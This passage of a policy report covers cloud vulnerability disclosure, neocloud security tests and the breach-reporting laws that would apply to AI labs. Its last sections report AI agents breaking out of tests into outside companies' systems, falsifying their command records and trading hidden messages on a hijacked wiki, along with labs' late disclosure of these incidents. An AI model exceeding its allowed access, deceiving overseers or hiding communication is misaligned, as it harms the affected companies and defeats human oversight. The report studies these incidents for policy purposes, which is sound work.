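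An embargo follows while the maker writes the fix. Nanos and colleagues say the standard length is 90 days and criticise the chip company AMD for holding one researcher to 124 days. The finder can normally publish when the period ends, even if there is no fix, which gives the maker a reason to hurry.

Some software makers share a finished fix with selected companies before they publish it. Jeremy Stanley works on the vulnerability team of OpenStack, open-source software for running clouds. Stanley (2026) told a public security mailing list that projects he works on send advance notices to a private list for companies that distribute Linux. The projects also notify about 100 organisations that have asked for this because they redistribute the software or run it commercially for the public. These organisations can adapt the fix to their own copies and release it on the day of the announcement.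 The projects' official releases may come days or weeks later, and sometimes months.

The flaw then needs a CVE number. Companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft can assign CVE numbers to flaws in their own products. The public notice normally gives the CVE number, the affected versions and the version that fixes the flaw.

Every company that runs the software then has to install the fix, and disclosure rules set no deadline for that. Even a hyperscaler can take weeks. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*, Google listed repaired versions of its container service four days after a Linux flaw called Copy Fail was announced on 30 April 2026. But for Fragnesia, a similar flaw announced on 14 May, the repaired versions for machines running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, came 63 days later.

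### Flaws that a provider can fix alone

Until 2024, cloud providers usually did not disclose flaws they could fix without customers' help. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) describes the common understanding that customers who had no update to install needed no further information to stay secure.

In June 2024, Microsoft announced that it would issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services whether or not customers had to act. It tags the ones that need no action "exclusively-hosted-service" so that customers can filter them out. Google Cloud adopted much the same policy later that year, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*.

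New rules for companies that issue CVEs had encouraged the change. Under these rules, a company should publish a flaw if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone else needs to act on it or assess the risk. A dangerous flaw therefore qualifies even after the provider has repaired it everywhere. But the rules recommend publication without requiring it, and the company responsible for the flaw judges how harmful it could have been.

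Both companies were still publishing such CVEs in 2026. Security Point Break (2026) reported that Microsoft issued them throughout May, including one for a flaw with a severity score of 10 out of 10 in Azure DevOps, a service for software developers. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-35435 (GCVE-0-2026-35435)* (2026) records another from that month in Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's service for building AI applications. Google's bulletins show roughly which flaws it assigns CVEs to.

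| Date in 2026 | Google service | What the flaw allowed | Google's rating | CVE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 February | Vertex AI, for building and running AI models | An outsider could steal or tamper with customers' models | High | Yes |
| 22 June | App Engine, for running web applications | Leaked other tenants' request logs | High | Yes |
| 22 June | Cloud Logging | An attacker could divert a customer's logs | Medium | No |
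| 24 June | Firebase Studio, for building applications | A user could download other tenants' source code | High | Yes |
| 13 July | Developer Connect, which links Google to outside code stores | Stored secrets could be retrieved without a check on the user's own permissions | Medium | No |
| 13 July | BigQuery and two other data services | A user could take over another tenant's code repository | Critical | Yes |

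Google does more than it promised by also assigning CVEs to flaws it rates as high severity. The Cloud Logging flaw shows the weakness of letting the provider choose the rating. A lab relies on its logs to detect intruders, and would probably consider it serious if they were sent to a stranger. Google published a bulletin about the flaw but assigned no CVE, so a security team whose tools track only CVEs would have missed it.

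The Firebase Studio flaw also weakens the old argument for not disclosing flaws that providers can fix without customers' help. Google repaired the flaw itself, but suggested that customers who had stored keys in the service might want to replace them. A provider's repair stops further access but doesn't protect keys that someone may already have copied.

A CVE for a hosted service also gives the customer fairly little information. Secure ISS's *Microsoft discloses three critical Azure vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that one of the three, in Azure's container service, scored 10 out of 10 for severity, and that Microsoft had not given a range of affected versions. Most of Google's entries for repaired services omit how long the flaw was open. A customer who wants to know whether anyone exploited the flaw has to search its own logs, if it has the right ones, or ask the provider.

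The Atlantic Council argues that public data on cloud security is distorted because providers decide which flaws to disclose. The two policies also fall short of the comprehensive disclosure that the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended. But requiring providers to publish every minor flaw would make the serious ones harder to notice, and Microsoft added its filter because some customers did not want even the critical notices. A reasonable minimum would be to publish a CVE for any repaired flaw that could have let one tenant reach another's data, however the provider rated it.

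Some flaws that a hyperscaler can fix without any action from its customers take smaller clouds a lot of work. In July and August 2026, Google announced two flaws in KVM, the part of Linux that divides a server into virtual machines. Either could have let a tenant break out of its virtual machine. Google fixed its own servers while they were running, and told anyone who operated their own KVM servers to install the fix as soon as their Linux supplier released it. The August notice suggests Google protected its servers before some suppliers had a fix ready. If so, neoclouds that depended on those suppliers were still exposed after the flaw became public.

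### Public databases of cloud flaws

The main US database, the National Vulnerability Database, organises flaws by CVE, so it misses cloud flaws that never get one. According to the Atlantic Council, the agency that runs the database acknowledged in early 2025 that its backlog was still growing, after submissions rose by 32% in 2024.

Wiz supports a volunteer alternative, the Open Cloud Vulnerability and Security Issue Database, which gathers cloud flaws from scattered blogs and notices but can list only those already published. Another project, run by the industry group ONUG, aims to give different providers' security notifications a common format. The Atlantic Council considers both valuable but notes that neither can compel providers to take part.

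Nobody systematically checks whether a flaw found in one cloud also exists in the others, even though services that companies built separately can have the same flaw if they used the same open-source code or the same design. A researcher who finds such a flaw in Azure will report it to Microsoft, which has no routine way to find out whether Google or CoreWeave has it too. The Atlantic Council wants the White House's cyber office to lead a government-backed system for sharing data on these flaws. The system would have to limit early access carefully, because a list of unrepaired flaws in the largest clouds would be very useful to an attacker.

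Reports about AI models have the same problem. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Eight of the 12 systems coordinated with other organisations in some way, but recipients did not pass reports on by default, so anyone who found a flaw in several companies' models had to notify each company separately. Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one report to several developers and coordinators at once. A similar form for cloud flaws would save researchers work, though someone would still have to decide which cloud providers to include.

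### What SemiAnalysis found at 25 providers

From April to July 2026, Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters, or groups of linked GPU servers, at 25 providers. They looked for flaws that were already public, some for more than three years, and for mistakes in how providers had set up their systems. They discovered no new flaws.

At some providers, the testers could see details of other tenants because the provider had left a management network open or had not properly separated tenants' networks, storage or monitoring. At others, they broke out of a container or virtual machine and took control of the server it ran on. Some mistakes exposed other tenants' data, including the traffic of publicly sold inference services. In the worst case, one tenant could run commands on another's machines, though the testers demonstrated this only between two of their own accounts.

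The exposed customers included banks, telecoms companies, universities, AI labs and the national intelligence agency of a country with one of the ten largest economies. The testers reported this immediately, and the provider patched it within a week. The agency's information appeared in a monitoring system where one access key gave access to every tenant's records. The records the testers describe there are mostly about activity, such as how busy the GPUs were, the names of projects and the tenants' own customers. Exposing them is less damaging than the theft of files, but an intelligence agency would not want another customer to have them.

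The provider with the worst failure took much longer to fix its flaws. Some of its software was more than two years out of date, and the testers followed up several times over a few months before it finished the repairs. One of its tenants was an inference provider that sold the public access to AI models. An intruder could have read the prompts of the inference provider's customers, and might have been able to change the models' answers. An altered answer could let the intruder attack the computer of a programmer whose AI agent runs commands without asking. The inference provider's customers had no contract with the neocloud, and nothing in Nanos and colleagues' account indicates that anyone told them about the flaws.

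The testers also found the Toolkit flaw that Wiz had reported to Nvidia. At several providers, they used it to break out of a container and take over the virtual machine around it, though the virtual machine still separated them from other tenants. Nvidia had published the fix at least nine months earlier, so advance notice would not have helped these providers. Only a handful of the providers had an automated system for tracking security bulletins, and most of the others patched on a fixed cycle of a month or longer.

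The tests are good evidence that these failures exist but weaker evidence of how common they are, because Nanos and colleagues describe them case by case and don't count how many providers had each kind. *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds* (Prior, 2026) quotes Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, who wrote that some leading neoclouds "lack basic understanding of tenant isolation mechanisms". It also reports that Wendell found only one neocloud secure enough for customers' work. His account as a customer adds only a little support, because he did not publish test results or name the companies that fell short.

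### How the providers replied

One provider had left out a network security setting. It told the testers that the cluster was unfinished because staff had rushed to get them the machines. That may well be true, but a provider rushing to deliver to a paying customer could make the same mistake.

Another provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or reword a sentence about an earlier test, in which SemiAnalysis had been able to see other machines on the provider's network. The team objected because the sentence could damage the brand and engineers had fixed the problem by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the finding and corrected the month of the test. The marketing team had a fair point that readers should know about the repair, but the finding should stay because customers who were on that network before the fix still need to know about the problem.

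The provider with the worst failure had used vCluster, a program that divides a group of servers among tenants, in a way that its maker advises against. The maker agreed on its blog that tenants need stronger separation, and suggested that providers choose the weaker arrangement because of how quickly companies are now installing GPUs. The maker has an interest in blaming the set-up rather than the product, but SemiAnalysis also blamed the set-up.

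Other providers were slow, did not answer or were, in Nanos and colleagues' words, "directly confrontational".

### Whether to name a vulnerable provider

SemiAnalysis did not name the providers with serious failures. It named Azure, but only for an outdated Nvidia driver in one of the environments it tested.

Naming a provider before it has fixed a flaw tells attackers where to look. This reason for withholding names mostly no longer applied when SemiAnalysis published on 30 August. It had given every provider 90 days, none had missed the deadline, and in each case it had either checked the fix or received written confirmation of one. SemiAnalysis may also have withheld names because the providers lend it the clusters it tests and might stop if they expected bad publicity.

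Silence about which providers were affected harms their tenants. SemiAnalysis broke in using publicly known flaws, so somebody else could have done the same earlier. A bank that rented from one of the 25 providers can't tell from the article whether other tenants could see its data, so it has no particular reason to search its logs or replace its keys. SemiAnalysis could have offered anonymity only to providers that told their tenants what had been exposed and for how long. That would have given tenants the information they needed without publishing the providers' names.

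Publicly naming a provider for weak security does not have to ruin its business. According to vCluster, SemiAnalysis criticised CoreWeave by name in March 2025 for not separating tenants well enough in an older product. CoreWeave now cites SemiAnalysis's praise and top rating in its marketing.

When a provider was slow or hostile, SemiAnalysis privately warned the provider's investors and its current and prospective customers. Nanos and colleagues report that this led to a good outcome every time, though they acknowledge that this is their own view. The warnings probably did speed up repairs, since a neocloud negotiating a large contract can't easily ignore the customer's questions about security. Current customers could also move sensitive work elsewhere until the flaws were fixed.

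The case for warning investors is weaker than the case for warning cloud customers. Investors can put pressure on managers, but they have no data on the servers to protect, and they can profit from news that others don't have. SemiAnalysis sells research on these companies. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) wrote in a later article, *Cybersecurity Monday*, that subscribers to one of SemiAnalysis's paid products had been the first to hear about demand for the labs' security services. There is no evidence that SemiAnalysis sold its warnings about neoclouds or gave them to subscribers first. But it would avoid that suspicion by warning cloud customers and letting investors learn from the public report.

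SemiAnalysis also benefits if companies worry about neocloud security, because they may then pay more attention to its ratings. This is a reason to be careful with its general claims about the industry, but it matters less for the individual findings. Providers could check those on their own machines, and they fixed many of the flaws.

### Advance notice and bug bounties at neoclouds

A neocloud can learn about flaws early by joining a software maker's early notice programme or by paying outsiders to report flaws in its own systems (a bug bounty).

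Nanos and colleagues do not name any neocloud that belongs to Nvidia's programme. Nvidia's bulletin on the Toolkit flaw went to everyone at once, so it does not show which neoclouds are members either, and a lab will have to ask whether its own gets advance notice.

Together, which also sells inference, is the only neocloud that Nanos and colleagues know of with a paid bug bounty programme. The others offer at most a contact address, which lets researchers report flaws they have already found but gives them no incentive to look for more.

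The hyperscalers do much more. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all publish rules on what researchers may test and promise not to take legal action against those who follow the rules. Microsoft and Google pay six-figure sums for the most serious flaws. The Atlantic Council cites Google's own figure of about $3.6 million paid in cloud bounties over a year. None of these companies has to publish what researchers find, so a bounty can improve a provider's security without customers learning about the flaw.

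### Whether embargoes still work

An early notice programme is useful only if attackers don't find the flaw during the embargo. In 2026, many open-source developers began to doubt that they could rely on this, because researchers using AI models were finding the same flaws at the same time.

In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (April 2026), Stanley wrote that he was tempted to treat any flaw found with AI as easy for others to find, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo. He also worried that companies might train their models on what researchers typed into them, and that a secret flaw could then appear in answers to other users. He suggested that developers not use AI to write fixes for embargoed flaws. That precaution is harder to justify when the model runs on the developer's own machine, because the data stays there.

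Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads work on its kernel, proposed in May that the kernel's developers treat every security flaw found by AI as public. "AI detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret," he wrote, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. Private reports also wasted developers' time because people couldn't see one another's reports and kept sending duplicates. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior kernel developer, agreed but wanted full reproducers (code that triggers a flaw) kept private.

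The kernel's documentation now requires anyone who finds a flaw with AI to treat it as public and to share the reproducer only with developers who ask for it. According to the document, the security team has found that several researchers report such flaws at once, "often on the same day". Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, wrote that others seemed to agree, including the makers of three widely used programs for looking up internet addresses.

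Others think publication makes things worse. Peisach (2026), replying to Torvalds and Kroah-Hartman on the kernel's mailing list, accepted that anyone could find such a flaw but argued that an announcement alerts people who weren't looking for it. His example was Dirty Frag, a Linux flaw that became public, with its own website, before it had a patch or a CVE. A contributor to the public security list, whom Bachmeyer (2026) quoted in a reply, called public reports "absurd" because they put developers under time pressure and help attackers.

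Cloud providers need time to test an update, and they may have to move or stop customers' work to install it, which is expensive if the customer is a lab in the middle of a training run. Labs have also kept some of their own discoveries private. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, restricted access to the weaknesses in cryptography that their models found in 2026.

The kernel's rule for other flaws looks like a sensible compromise. Once a fix exists, the developers may hold it back for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, and only to allow for testing and large-scale installation. On the private list for Linux distributors, the embargo starts with the first message, so it can end before a fix is ready. Having a finished fix for a week helps a cloud provider more than knowing for two months that one is coming, and the shorter period gives attackers less time to find the flaw themselves.

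Even a week may be too long to keep a flaw secret if several people have reported it on the same day. If several honest researchers have found it, a provider should assume that an attacker has too. The argument for publication is weaker for flaws in a cloud provider's own control systems, because outsiders can't give those systems' code to an AI model to read. It is also weaker when only one person has reported the flaw, although an attacker may have found it and kept quiet.

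Nanos and colleagues provide support for both sides of this dispute. They recommend Nvidia's early notice programme, but they also relay the view of friends on security teams that such programmes no longer matter, because access to the best AI models counts for more than membership. In August, they checked whether AI had increased the number of published CVEs. They found no clear increase for five programs that GPU clouds commonly use, including Nvidia's GPU driver. They did find one across Nvidia's and AMD's AI software as a whole, but it might only reflect faster development and heavier use. By 30 November, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues had listed rising CVE counts among the signs of "the biggest change in the history of cybersecurity".

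CVE counts can't settle this question, because they don't record how many people found each flaw or when. The companies that receive vulnerability reports have that information. If Nvidia published how often two researchers had reported the same flaw during an embargo, and how many days apart, cloud providers could judge how much time its early notice really gives them.

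## What the law requires companies to report

Uber told state attorneys general about its drivers' stolen records in November 2026 because state laws required it to. Those laws are meant to warn consumers. Other laws are meant to inform investors, help governments protect essential services, or let regulators monitor powerful AI models. One theft can fall under all of them. An invented example helps show which companies would learn anything from the resulting reports.

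### A theft at a neocloud

A lab rents GPUs from a hyperscaler, and the hyperscaler rents some of them from a neocloud with a data centre in Finland. On Monday 7 December 2026, the neocloud's staff discover that an intruder has copied a large volume of files from these machines. They tell the hyperscaler on Wednesday 9 December, and the hyperscaler tells the lab on Friday 11 December.

The lab then works out that most of the files held part of a model it has not released. One listed the names and passport numbers of 1,500 people the lab pays to test its models, 900 in California and 600 in the EU. As far as anyone knows, the theft has not led to any injury. The neocloud and the hyperscaler have shares listed in the United States and sell their services in Europe. The lab is privately owned and has signed the EU's code of practice for AI developers.

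Some of the laws that might apply had not taken effect by that date.

| Law | Whom it binds | When the duty took effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's breach-notice law | Companies that hold Californians' personal data | 2003, with a 30-day deadline from January 2026 |
| US securities rule on material incidents | Companies with listed shares | December 2023 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest AI models | January 2026 |
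| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Developers of the largest AI models | Not until January 2027 |
| CIRCIA, the US law on critical infrastructure | Companies in critical sectors, as the final rule defines them | Not yet |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Companies that handle the personal data of people in the EU | May 2018 |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Providers of essential services, including clouds and data centres | National laws due by October 2024 |
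| EU AI Act, duty to report serious incidents | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

### The neocloud and the hyperscaler

The neocloud's tightest deadlines come from NIS2. A cloud or data-centre provider must send its national authority an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a "significant" incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. Under a 2024 EU regulation, an incident at a cloud provider can count as significant if an apparently malicious act has compromised the confidentiality of data in the service. The copying of the files meets that test. The early warning is due on Tuesday 8 December, so the authority could learn of the theft three days before the lab does.

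NIS2 is much vaguer about customers. A provider must inform them "where appropriate" if an incident is likely to harm the service they receive. Copying files doesn't interrupt the service, so the neocloud's lawyers could argue that the service wasn't harmed. Another provision requires providers to tell customers what they can do about a significant threat that might affect them. This fits the example better, because the lab could replace its keys. But the neocloud's customer is the hyperscaler, which would then have to decide whether it had to give the lab the same advice.

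The duty to report is clearer for the passport numbers. Under the GDPR, the company that decides why and how to use personal data is its "controller", and a company that handles the data on the controller's behalf is a "processor". The lab is the controller, the hyperscaler is its processor, and the neocloud is a processor working for the hyperscaler. A processor that learns of a breach must tell the controller "without undue delay". Here, the neocloud would normally tell the hyperscaler, which would then tell the lab. California's law requires a company that holds personal data it doesn't own to notify the owner immediately after discovering a breach.

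Neither law sets a deadline in hours. Taking two days at each step might count as prompt under the GDPR, but would be hard to call immediate under California's law.

The neocloud may also not know that it holds personal data. The lab keeps the neocloud's staff out of its files, so they saw a large volume of data leave but couldn't tell that one file among thousands contained passport numbers. Both data-protection duties apply only when personal data is breached, so a lab that locks its supplier out of its files also weakens the supplier's legal reason to warn it. Restricting access is still the right way to protect a model, but the lab can't count on data-protection law to get it a quick warning.

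The neocloud may also have to tell its investors. A company with shares listed in the United States must file a public report within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. It must make that decision without unreasonable delay. A neocloud that depends on a few very large customers would probably consider this theft material, because one of them might leave. If it made that decision on Monday 14 December, the filing would be due on Friday 18 December, and its other tenants could read it. The filing must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business. It can leave out technical details that would hinder the repair, so a tenant would learn of the incident but not what to search for. The US attorney general can delay a filing that would endanger national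 security or public safety.

The hyperscaler has similar duties, but its deadlines start later. It sold the capacity as its own service, so the theft probably counts as its own incident under NIS2, with deadlines running from 9 December, when the neocloud told it about the theft. It must also tell the lab about the personal data. It is much less likely to owe investors a report, because one theft from one customer is a small matter for a company with revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A small provider may therefore have to disclose a breach publicly when a large one would not, even if the customer lost the same files.

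### The lab and its testers' passport numbers

The lab has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to tell a data-protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Under guidance from the EU's data-protection authorities, a controller counts as aware once its processor has told it. The lab's 72 hours therefore run from Friday 11 December to Monday 14 December and don't include the four days that its suppliers took. If the risk to the testers is high, which is likely with passport numbers, the lab must tell them too.

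In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and requiring a report only when the risk is high. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the change, and the 72-hour rule applies until they do.

The lab must notify affected Californians within 30 days of discovering the breach or learning of it from someone else, so by 10 January 2027. The law allows more time if the lab needs it to determine the scope of the breach. Because the breach affects more than 500 Californians, the lab must also send the state's attorney general a copy of the notice within 15 days of notifying those residents. Uber took 32 days, so a company can need about a month even when its supplier warns it promptly.

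### The stolen model

The AI laws cover the lab's most valuable files, its model weights, less fully. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "critical safety incident" to include unauthorised access to, or theft of, a frontier model's weights. The definition applies to any model trained with enough computing power, whether or not the lab has released it. But theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), so the lab in the example does not have to report to California about the model.

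If somebody later used the stolen model to injure people, the lab would have 15 days after discovering this to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the lab would have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. These deadlines are reasonable for managing harm that has begun, but far too late for finding the stolen files.

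New York and Illinois will require faster reports of the same narrow set of incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) gives 72 hours as the limit in both states. In the version that Hochul agreed to before the final text, the 72 hours began when the developer decided that a critical safety incident had occurred, which gives a company some room to postpone the decision (Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025). According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York's reporting duty covers every developer of frontier models, including those too small for the law's heavier obligations.

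Europe's AI Act comes closer to covering the theft. Its Article 55, which the law firm act legal quotes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice sets specific deadlines. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives these as five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The code also allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. It treats the theft of a model's weights as a cybersecurity breach, so the lab's report would be due on 16 December.

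The lab could dispute this deadline because the code is voluntary. Most leading Western labs have signed it, but Meta has not (Euronews, 2026). The Act also defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta note that the Commission counts cybersecurity breaches too, but only in non-binding advice. The lab could also point out that it has never released the model. The same question arose in July with OpenAI's agents, and the Commission and its critics are now arguing about it.

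### CIRCIA, still waiting

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) might do the most to warn other companies. Congress passed it in 2022, but companies don't have to report until CISA issues a final rule. CISA missed Congress's deadline, moved the date to May 2026, and then expected to finish by September, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026) reports that CISA sent the rule to the White House on 1 October. The rule was still awaiting review there on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

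Under the rule, a company in a critical sector will have 72 hours to report a substantial incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The Act's list of substantial incidents includes break-ins through a compromised cloud provider, so a cloud customer may have to report a breach that began on the provider's systems. Paubox notes that the rule's scope is not yet settled. It will very probably cover large cloud providers but might not cover AI labs.

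The Act also requires CISA to immediately review reports of ongoing threats for technical traces that it can anonymize and share with others. In the example, CISA could send the intruder's network addresses to other neoclouds within days. Until the rule takes effect, CISA depends on companies to fill in its reporting form voluntarily. In November, it added more detailed questions about attackers' methods to the form.

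### Who would hear about the theft

The table sets out each company's position. All dates assume that nobody asks for, or takes, extra time.

| Company | Law | Whom it must tell | What starts the clock | Deadline | Do the other companies hear? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neocloud | NIS2 | National authority | Learning of the incident, 7 December | 8 December, 10 December and 10 January | Only if the service may suffer or customers can act against a threat |
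| Neocloud | GDPR and California's breach law | The company it holds the data for | Learning of a breach of personal data | Promptly; no number of hours | Yes: the hyperscaler, and the lab through it |
| Neocloud | Securities rule | Investors | Deciding that the incident is material | Four business days | Yes, in a public filing |
| Hyperscaler | NIS2 | National authority | Hearing from the neocloud, 9 December | 10 December, 12 December and 12 January | Same as for the neocloud |
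| Hyperscaler | GDPR and California's breach law | The lab | Learning of a breach of personal data | Promptly; no number of hours | Yes: the lab |
| Hyperscaler | Securities rule | Investors, but only if material, which is unlikely | Deciding that the incident is material | Four business days | Only if it files |
| Lab | GDPR | Data-protection authority, and the testers if their risk is high | Hearing from the hyperscaler, 11 December | 14 December for the authority; testers without undue delay | No |
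| Lab | California's breach law | Californian testers, then the attorney general | Hearing from the hyperscaler, 11 December | 10 January, then up to 15 days more | No, though the attorney general publishes such notices |
| Lab | AI Act and code of practice | AI Office, if the duty covers an unreleased model | Learning of the breach, 11 December | 16 December | No |
| Lab | SB 53 | Nobody, unless the theft leads to death or injury | Discovering the death or injury | 15 days | No |
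| Any of the three | CIRCIA | Nobody yet | Reasonably believing that a substantial incident has occurred | 72 hours, once the rule takes effect | CISA is to pass on anonymous technical details |

If every duty applied except the doubtful ones, the theft would require about nine notices. Two would go to a company in the chain, and neither has a fixed deadline.

If the intruder had copied only the model and not the passport numbers, the law would no longer require either of those notices. The neocloud would still have to warn a national authority within a day, and it might have to tell investors. But apart from the loosely worded provisions of NIS2, none of these laws would require it to tell the lab about the theft. The lab's contract might, so its wording is very important.

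SB 53, the RAISE Act and Article 55 put reporting duties on the company that develops a model, because the developer decides how to train and test it. A company that hosts the model has no reporting duty under these laws, even though it may be the only one that saw the files leave. If the host doesn't tell the lab, the lab doesn't know it has anything to report, and its deadlines never start. This gap seems unintended. Legislators wrote the AI laws to protect the public from harmful models, and the breach-notice laws to protect people whose personal data a company had lost.

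The authorities that receive the reports could pass them on, but they have limited reasons to, and some face restrictions. California exempts SB 53 reports from public-records requests, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. Beginning in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary with the companies' names removed, according to a California Legislature analysis. The summary may help lawmakers decide whether the law works, but it would come months too late to warn another neocloud about the same intruder.

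The reports may also contain little that another company could use. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, New York will require the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally, none of which would help a security team search its logs.

A newer EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, requires makers of commercial software to inform affected users when an intruder exploits a flaw in their product. They must also send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation. The Act set 11 September 2026 as the start of these duties. They would have been useful in July, when OpenAI's agents had already exploited flaws in a program that JFrog's other customers were running. But the duties apply to makers of software products, and the intruder in the example could just as easily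 have entered the neocloud with a leaked password, which the duties would not cover.

### Incidents that no definition fits

SB 53 would probably not have required a report on OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Three of them require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

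All of those conditions have to hold. Arnold and Llerena thought the July attack might satisfy the condition about tests, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had not set out to see whether they would attack a real company. They were less sure about deception, since in July the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's investigators found in August that some agents had falsified the record of their commands, which makes deception easier to argue. The catastrophic risk condition is still the hardest to meet. The attack caused limited damage and no injuries, and almost any improvement in a model's hacking ability could be said to raise the risk slightly.

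Arnold and Llerena object that a company often can't tell whether these conditions hold until it has investigated, but the purpose of a report is to start an investigation. This is a strong point against the definition.

Several other incidents in 2026 had victims but no obvious legal deadline for reporting. OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki and exchanged messages there for two months, in about 18,000 posts. The Next Web points out that nobody has shown any theft or measurable damage, so neither the code's five-day deadline nor its 15-day deadline clearly applies. Outside researchers found the posts, so a duty to report would have depended on a company that had not noticed the problem.

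Governments have also learned of incidents late. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during a test run by an outside lab. Google told the public almost two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) gives Google's explanation that the model found information online and guessed credentials that it took to be within the scope of the test. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape so far has clearly met the definition in the state laws, and that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report one.

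Companies are even less likely to have to report a near miss. NIS2 defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised data or services but didn't, and invites companies to report them voluntarily. OpenAI's warnings in May and June 2026 show why near misses matter. Hugging Face would have benefited greatly from hearing about the agents' message board two weeks before the attack. But a law that made labs report every odd thing an agent does would produce thousands of reports, and a regulator might have thought the one about the message board was as unimportant as OpenAI's on-call staff did.

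### The European Commission's inquiries

On 31 July 2026, Reuters reported that the European Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by their models (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Anthropic had found that Claude got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. On 2 August, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

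It is a little unclear when the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article by a Chinese legal commentator, says that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed on 29 August that requests had gone to the most advanced developers. The article puts the total at more than 30 companies. Later coverage dates the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic to October. The Commission may have sent a general round in August and a more specific one afterwards, or journalists may have learned in October about letters that were already several weeks old.

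According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), Virkkunen told a scientific panel on 9 October that the requests covered three topics. One was security, including whether labs run models in environments the models cannot break out of. In a speech on 14 October, she said the other two were outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Both labs had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. A lawyer told The Next Web in August that a lab can be fined solely for refusing to answer a formal request or for giving misleading answers.

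That same October day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He added that the Act's drafters had never imagined agents escaping from tests.

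A Commission official, speaking anonymously, described a narrower position to Euronews than the one Scannell criticized. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said the attack on Hugging Face had met that condition. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

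Scannell's reading probably fits the wording of the definition better, because the definition depends on what the developer is using the model for and whether it has gone on sale, not on where its effects are felt. The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the Act, since it would be odd for a law about large-scale risks to cover a chatbot on sale in Paris but not a more dangerous model that had broken into companies there.

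The exemption may also cover less of the July attack than it seems to. Arnold and Llerena say the agents ran on two models and describe only one as unreleased, although The Next Web relays OpenAI's statement that the research model was chiefly responsible. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

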